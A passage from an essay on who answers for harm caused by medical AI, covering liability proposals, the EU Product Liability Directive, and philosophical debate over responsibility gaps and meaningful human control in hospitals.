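
In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

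The principle behind this is reasonable, because a surgeon who follows the instructions and sees a convincing but false position on the screen could have done little to prevent the injury, while the maker could have tested the software. But the words "as intended" could let the maker avoid liability. The maker writes the instructions, and it could tell surgeons to confirm every position by other means before they act. Almost any surgeon who injured a patient while relying on the screen would then have used it wrongly. As with a signed note, the company would have made the clinician responsible for the last check and for any error.

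Protecting doctors from liability could also leave the patient worse off. If Ralph could not sue a surgeon who had used TruDi as intended, she would have to prove a defect to get anything from the companies. The AMA's proposals on disclosure and insurance would help her, but a legislature might pass the protection for doctors without them.

Contracts can protect the company from liability even when no one else is protected. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a program that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. However, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

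Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because flaws are hard to spot in software that hospitals can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for generative AI devices and not add monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. Each group wants rules that would shift more of the work or cost to others. Hospitals could at least test a device's results on their own patients, which its maker may be unable to do.

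The dispute is sharper over AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control and be responsible for the agents. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him as saying that the health system is responsible for now. Hospitals fear, among other things, that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

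Control and responsibility are hard to separate in these negotiations. A hospital that can't see why an agent changed a prescription, or stop it from doing so again, has a good argument that the company should share liability. The company can reply that it doesn't choose the patients or decide which records the agent may read. Anderson points to a sign of change in Utah, where the state is considering shared liability and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance.

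### The European Union's new rules

The European Union addresses Ralph's main difficulty, the lack of evidence, more directly than the American proposals do. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and bars companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person.

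The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has. The order must be proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
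- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury.

Another rule is aimed at complicated technology. If the patient has seen the company's evidence and proving her case is still excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link unless the company proves otherwise.

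A patient in Ralph's position would still have to sue before seeing the documents, and she would need some facts to begin with. The surgeon's notes and a scan of the damaged artery might be enough to make her claim plausible. If the company then withheld the record of what the screen had displayed, it would have to prove there was no defect. This gives companies a strong incentive to keep good records. The rule would be somewhat hard on a careful company that never had the record, so the duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal.

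TruDi's 2021 software would fall under the older rules, although a later update that substantially changed the product could bring it under the new ones. The directive also leaves claims against surgeons and hospitals to each country's own law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. If TruDi displayed the right position and the surgeon misread it, or a technician set up the system badly, the patient would have to prove negligence without these presumptions.

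## The dispute over responsibility gaps

Under the EU's new directive, a court can presume that a product was defective and make the company pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that when the product is a machine that learns, there may be nobody to blame, which they call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist and how much they matter.

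### Matthias's argument

Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on who controls it. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down a house with a candle, it is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. She is not to blame if the vehicle falls into a hole.

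He thinks learning machines will make such cases common. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine follows rules that come from its data and that no programmer wrote.
3. Its maker therefore can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case, and its user often can't either.
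4. It can therefore cause harm that no person controlled or could have foreseen.
5. Nobody is responsible for that harm.

The third step depends on how engineers build these machines. In conventional software, a programmer writes every instruction, and a colleague can read the program and find a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only give it test cases and look at the answers. Some machines also keep learning while in use, so a test result may soon be out of date, and the machine has to make some mistakes to improve.

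Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

### A missed cancer

One of his own examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A missed cancer is also the harder test, as when a hospital uses a program to sort chest X-rays. Suppose the program rates one man's X-ray as normal, so no radiologist reads it, and nine months later he learns that he has lung cancer, which was already visible on the X-ray.

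The developers trained and tested the program carefully, but they could not have predicted this error and cannot say exactly what produced it. The hospital tried the program on its own stored X-rays and found that the program missed about as many cancers as the hospital's radiologists did. The doctor who saw the man is not a radiologist and had no reason to doubt the result. On Matthias's view, it would be unjust to blame any of them.

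One remedy is to have an expert check every result, but Matthias replies that such programs exist for places where no expert is available. The experiments with planted errors also show that experts who do check a machine's output often miss its mistakes.

His argument is weaker if the program stopped learning before the hospital installed it, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did. The hospital can then measure how often the program is wrong, and the error rate should hold until the patients or the equipment change. The hospital could therefore foresee that the program would miss some cancers, though nobody could foresee that it would miss this man's. Much of the dispute is about whether being able to foresee some misses is enough to make someone responsible for a particular one.

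### Answering for the decision to use the machine

People can be to blame for harm they could not specifically predict. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but he is still to blame if he does. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies the same reasoning to a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. She can't excuse herself by saying that the crash was unpredictable.

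A hospital makes a similar decision when it chooses a threshold. Suppose its program will examine 10,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a cancer:

- Low threshold: the program misses 5 cancers and flags 900 healthy people
- High threshold: it misses 15 cancers and flags 200 healthy people

If the hospital picks the high threshold, it knows that about ten more patients will go home with an undetected cancer, though not which ten. If it chose that threshold only to save radiologists' time, without considering those patients, it deserves blame. But if it had good evidence that scans and biopsies on 700 more healthy people would do greater harm, the man with the missed cancer may have suffered without anyone being at fault. He can still ask the hospital to explain and defend its choice.

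Matthias writes in a footnote that a statistical fact about a machine, such as its error rate, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible for one. In another footnote he accepts that a company might be responsible for selling a risky machine without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". It is different because it concerns an earlier decision, but if somebody answers fully for that decision, it is hard to see what further responsibility is missing.

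In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

This leaves errors that nobody could have expected. The program might fail on images from a new X-ray machine in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Matthias is right that nobody would be responsible for that, but the same is true of a drug with a side effect too rare for any trial to detect. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make the same point about bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame.

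Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people do not yet agree on what counts as a reasonable precaution with AI. They also don't want engineers to settle it, because an engineer may honestly believe she did all anyone could expect when a properly informed public would disagree. Medical negligence law has faced the same problem, and courts have become less willing to let the profession alone decide what was reasonable. Many hospitals install models like the sepsis model without testing them, so a hospital that did the same could call itself careful if it were judged only by common practice.

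### Whether blame can adapt

Some philosophers think Matthias has too rigid an idea of responsibility. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of machine. Besides blaming one another, people ask for reasons, demand repairs and change what they expect in future. In the UCSF review after the Septra overdose, for example, staff had to explain themselves, although the hospital fired nobody.

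People can also agree to be responsible. Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) mentions two proposals for this. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person could accept blame in advance for what a machine does, and Maximilian Kiener proposed that a person could do so afterwards. A medical director might sign a statement before the X-ray program goes live that she will answer for its misses. A patient whose condition the program missed would then know whom to ask. But agreeing to take the blame does not make her deserve it, and a hospital could easily have somebody junior sign instead, which would put that person in a moral crumple zone.

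This disagreement is older than AI. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces it to the question of whether people are responsible because others have good reason to resent or thank them, or whether resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes merely respond to responsibility that already exists. A change in the practice of resenting and thanking people can change who is responsible on the first view, but not on the second. Tigard's reply fits the first view much better.

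### Whether a gap would be harmless

Peter Königs allows that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them" (quoted by Champagne). On Königs's account, anyone who was careless, reckless or malicious is still to blame, however independent the machine was, so a gap can arise only when nobody did anything wrong. He concludes that people still have a reason to take care, since carelessness would make them blameworthy. This is a reply to the usual worry that people will stop taking care if nobody is responsible for what machines do.

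Champagne answers that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. This is not a strong argument, because you can't show that a situation is bad from the meaning of a word. His better argument is that if holding people responsible deters harm, being unable to do so must have a downside.

But Champagne says that a gap arises only if the machine has something like free will. He does not count a machine as truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into what it did. No machine in the earlier cases meets that standard. Epic's developers chose antibiotics as a predictor, and a committee at Michigan chose the threshold.

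Königs is probably right about the incentives, provided somebody can find out who was careless, which is hard to do in a hospital. If it were certain that nobody was to blame for the missed cancer, the lack of a culprit would do little harm, but the patient usually can't tell whether everyone took care or someone hid a mistake.

John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. He has in mind tragic choices, in which every option seriously wrongs someone, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. People can pretend that the answer was easy, take responsibility and live with the guilt, or delegate the choice. Delegating it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine feels no guilt, so delegating to one spares people some of that burden.

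Sparing doctors guilt over a choice between two wrongs is a humane reason to use a machine, but it applies to few hospital decisions. A missed cancer, for example, is a mistake and involves no such choice. Even when a program allocates the last bed, someone decided how it ranks patients, and the family of a patient who died could reasonably ask that person why age counted more than the chance of recovery. The hospital would still have to explain the decision, even though the program might spare the doctor some guilt.

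### The hospital as a group agent

If no individual had enough control or knowledge, perhaps the hospital did. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with decisions that do not simply repeat what its members think. Suppose a committee of three has agreed to install a sepsis model only if it is accurate enough and there are enough staff to respond to its alerts:

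| Member | Accurate enough? | Enough staff? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee's rules require it to vote on the two questions and act on the answers, it will install the model even though two of its three members oppose installing it. Each member can truthfully say how they voted, but no single member's vote explains the decision, so it makes more sense to ask the hospital to explain it.

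Pettit thinks a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and has control over which one it takes. Hospitals usually meet these conditions. For example, a hospital can test its sepsis alerts and change their threshold, which no single doctor can do.

Group responsibility therefore helps with the problem of many hands, but it has limits. If no reasonable inquiry would have revealed an error in advance, neither the hospital nor its staff can be blamed for it. Punishing the hospital may also hurt the wrong people, such as patients who lose a clinic because of a fine. And managers may prefer to say that "the hospital" made a mistake because then nobody has to explain their own part. Bovens's approach of judging each person by their contribution is still useful after the hospital has accepted responsibility.

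### What the lost orders show

The menu, the mapping and the unknown queue in Spokane were conventional software that did not learn. Matthias treats such software as the easy case. He writes that its errors can always be found and fixed, and that the programmer can "rightly be held responsible". People could find and fix the errors in Spokane, but VA and Cerner still disputed who was responsible for them.

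This counts against the contrast Matthias draws between learning machines and conventional programs. He pictures one programmer who controls every detail of a conventional program, but few hospital systems have had such a person. Even the Therac-25, whose software had a single programmer, depended on other people's decisions. This does not refute his main claim that learning machines produce gaps, which is compatible with gaps arising in other ways.

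Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that learning machines did not create responsibility gaps, since bureaucracies and companies can produce them without such machines. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also counts collective agents among the sources of these gaps. It proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

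The Spokane case may not have been a responsibility gap, however. Some people at Cerner knew what the doctors did not, and the company could have changed the menu sooner. It was hard to prove who had told whom. This second, organisational problem mostly makes responsibility hard to find, whereas an unforeseeable error by a learning machine may mean that no one is responsible.

A hospital could have both problems at once. An unexpected error in a learning program would be much harder to recognise if three companies had supplied its parts and each blamed the others. Going back to ordinary software would not restore responsibility.

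In the cases involving learning programs, investigators mostly traced the faults to human choices, such as Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. This is only weak evidence that true gaps are rare, because an error that nobody could explain would be less likely to appear in a published study.

### Four gaps and diffused responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has confused several problems by using one word for them. Matthias was writing mainly about culpability, which is blame for doing wrong. They distinguish three other things that can be missing:

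| Gap | What is missing | Hospital example | Can better records close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | A careful hospital's program misses a cancer | Only if someone was in fact at fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why she accepted a diagnosis | Partly |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decisions to a forum | An agency relies on a supplier that keeps its methods secret | Largely, if the forum can demand them |
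| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Managers assume that testing a model is the vendor's job | No |

After the missed cancer, useful records would include the program's score, the test results the hospital saw when it chose the threshold, and any complaints from other hospitals. They might show that the developer had known about such misses and said nothing, in which case the supposed gap would be ordinary negligence. But if they showed that everyone had taken reasonable care, they would confirm the gap in culpability.

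A record can preserve a doctor's reasons for accepting a diagnosis only if she had reasons. Software that explains its answers may help her find some, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that an explanation may come only after the event and make sense only to a few experts. They also think a person can sometimes answer for using an opaque system without understanding how it works, if she knew its limits and her duty to prevent harm. This view is close to London's argument for measured accuracy.

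Public accountability depends most on records because the public often cannot see the people who make the important decisions. When public bodies automate their work, discretion moves from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private companies. In Spokane, VA OIG had the power to question both VA and Cerner, and without it VA OIG would not have obtained the minutes and emails.

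Records help least with active responsibility, which concerns what people do before harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways it can fail. A manager may not realise that testing the sepsis model is her duty, or she may know it but lack the skill or motivation. She needs training, time and perhaps a statistician. More paperwork could make things worse if she assumed that a complete file meant the system was safe.

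*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes a different difficulty, in which several parties could be responsible. Its example is a digital tumour board, where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment with the help of AI. Different people may bear the causal, moral and legal responsibility for a bad plan. This describes the TruDi lawsuits better than a gap does, since the surgeon, the hospital staff and the makers of the system could each be responsible.

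To a patient, having several parties who might be responsible may feel the same as having none, because each can send her to another. If responsibility is spread among them, she needs a forum that can collect evidence from everyone and divide the blame. But the forum can offer at most an explanation, and perhaps no-fault compensation, when there is a true responsibility gap.

### Meaningful human control

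Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems so that gaps are less likely. They use the idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. Such control requires more than having a person "in the loop". The nurse in San Francisco could have stopped the overdose at any moment, but she did not know what the barcode scan had checked.

In the version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, control has two conditions:

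- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and rules as well as its software, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, and knows that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for what it does.

Spokane failed both conditions at first. The psychiatrist had a good reason to see his suicidal patient in four weeks, but the system did not respond to that reason. Nobody at the hospital knew enough about the queue to answer for it. The later rule that a named employee must check the queue every day partly met the tracing condition. Duke's sepsis program did better, since its nurses knew the model and could take account of a doctor's reasons when they called.

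Practice Fusion's pain alert shows how much depends on the word "relevant", because the alert tracked the opioid manufacturer's reasons very well. The theory alone can't determine whose reasons ought to count.

Tracing does not refute Matthias either. If a machine is so unpredictable in a particular use that nobody can know its limits, it fails the tracing condition and people should not use it that way. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, but this seems more realistic when a hospital can decide about one use at a time. For example, it might let the X-ray program decide which images a radiologist reads first, but not which images go unread.

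### Whether control requires listening

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, connect this theory with Pozzi's work on opioid scores. They argue that epistemic justice is a precondition of control because a system can't track people's reasons if it never receives them. Patients and clinicians both have relevant reasons, and epistemic injustice stops those reasons from reaching the system.

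They describe three ways in which patients' reasons are lost. Staff may treat a patient only as a source of data. If staff repeatedly disbelieve a patient, she may lose confidence in her ability to explain herself. Or she may still be able to explain but keep quiet because she expects nobody to understand, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls "testimonial smothering". Clinicians who disagree with a score can also keep quiet if they fear for their licences.

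The first part of the argument is convincing in Kathryn's case. Only she could have provided the fact about her pets, and no improvement to the formula would have helped while the wrong prescriptions stayed in her record. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also cite research in which 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for drugs had cancer and needed additional care. A doctor who asked such a patient why she saw so many specialists would have learned the reason at once.

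The evidence for the other two mechanisms is thinner. Interviews show that some clinicians cut conversations short after seeing a worrying report, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio largely infer how patients react. They call it "easy to imagine" that patients would find it harder to speak up. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

Information can also fail to reach a system for reasons other than epistemic injustice. Nobody disbelieved the psychiatrist in Spokane, yet his order vanished. A doctor who fears for his licence may also refuse a patient he believes. Ending epistemic injustice would therefore not be enough for control. Not every loss of control is an injustice either, especially if Hummel is right that testimonial injustice requires prejudice. The article's title calls epistemic justice a "condition" for control, but the text also calls it an "important enabler",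 which is easier to defend.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that patients' testimony may matter less in radiology, where a program can work from the image alone. They may concede too much. If the man with the missed cancer had mentioned that he was coughing up blood, and somebody had acted on it, a radiologist could have looked at his X-ray that day.

Listening to a patient's reasons doesn't mean doing what the patient wants. Someone who is misusing opioids has reasons for asking for more, but a well-designed system should respond to the facts about that person, perhaps by offering treatment for addiction. Somebody has to judge which reasons are relevant, and that judgement may be wrong even when everyone has had a fair hearing.

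The article sets tracing aside, so it gives little guidance on who should answer for the system's errors. A hospital could consult patients with chronic pain about every stage of a score's design and still have nobody with the knowledge and authority to correct an entry like the one for Kathryn's pets.
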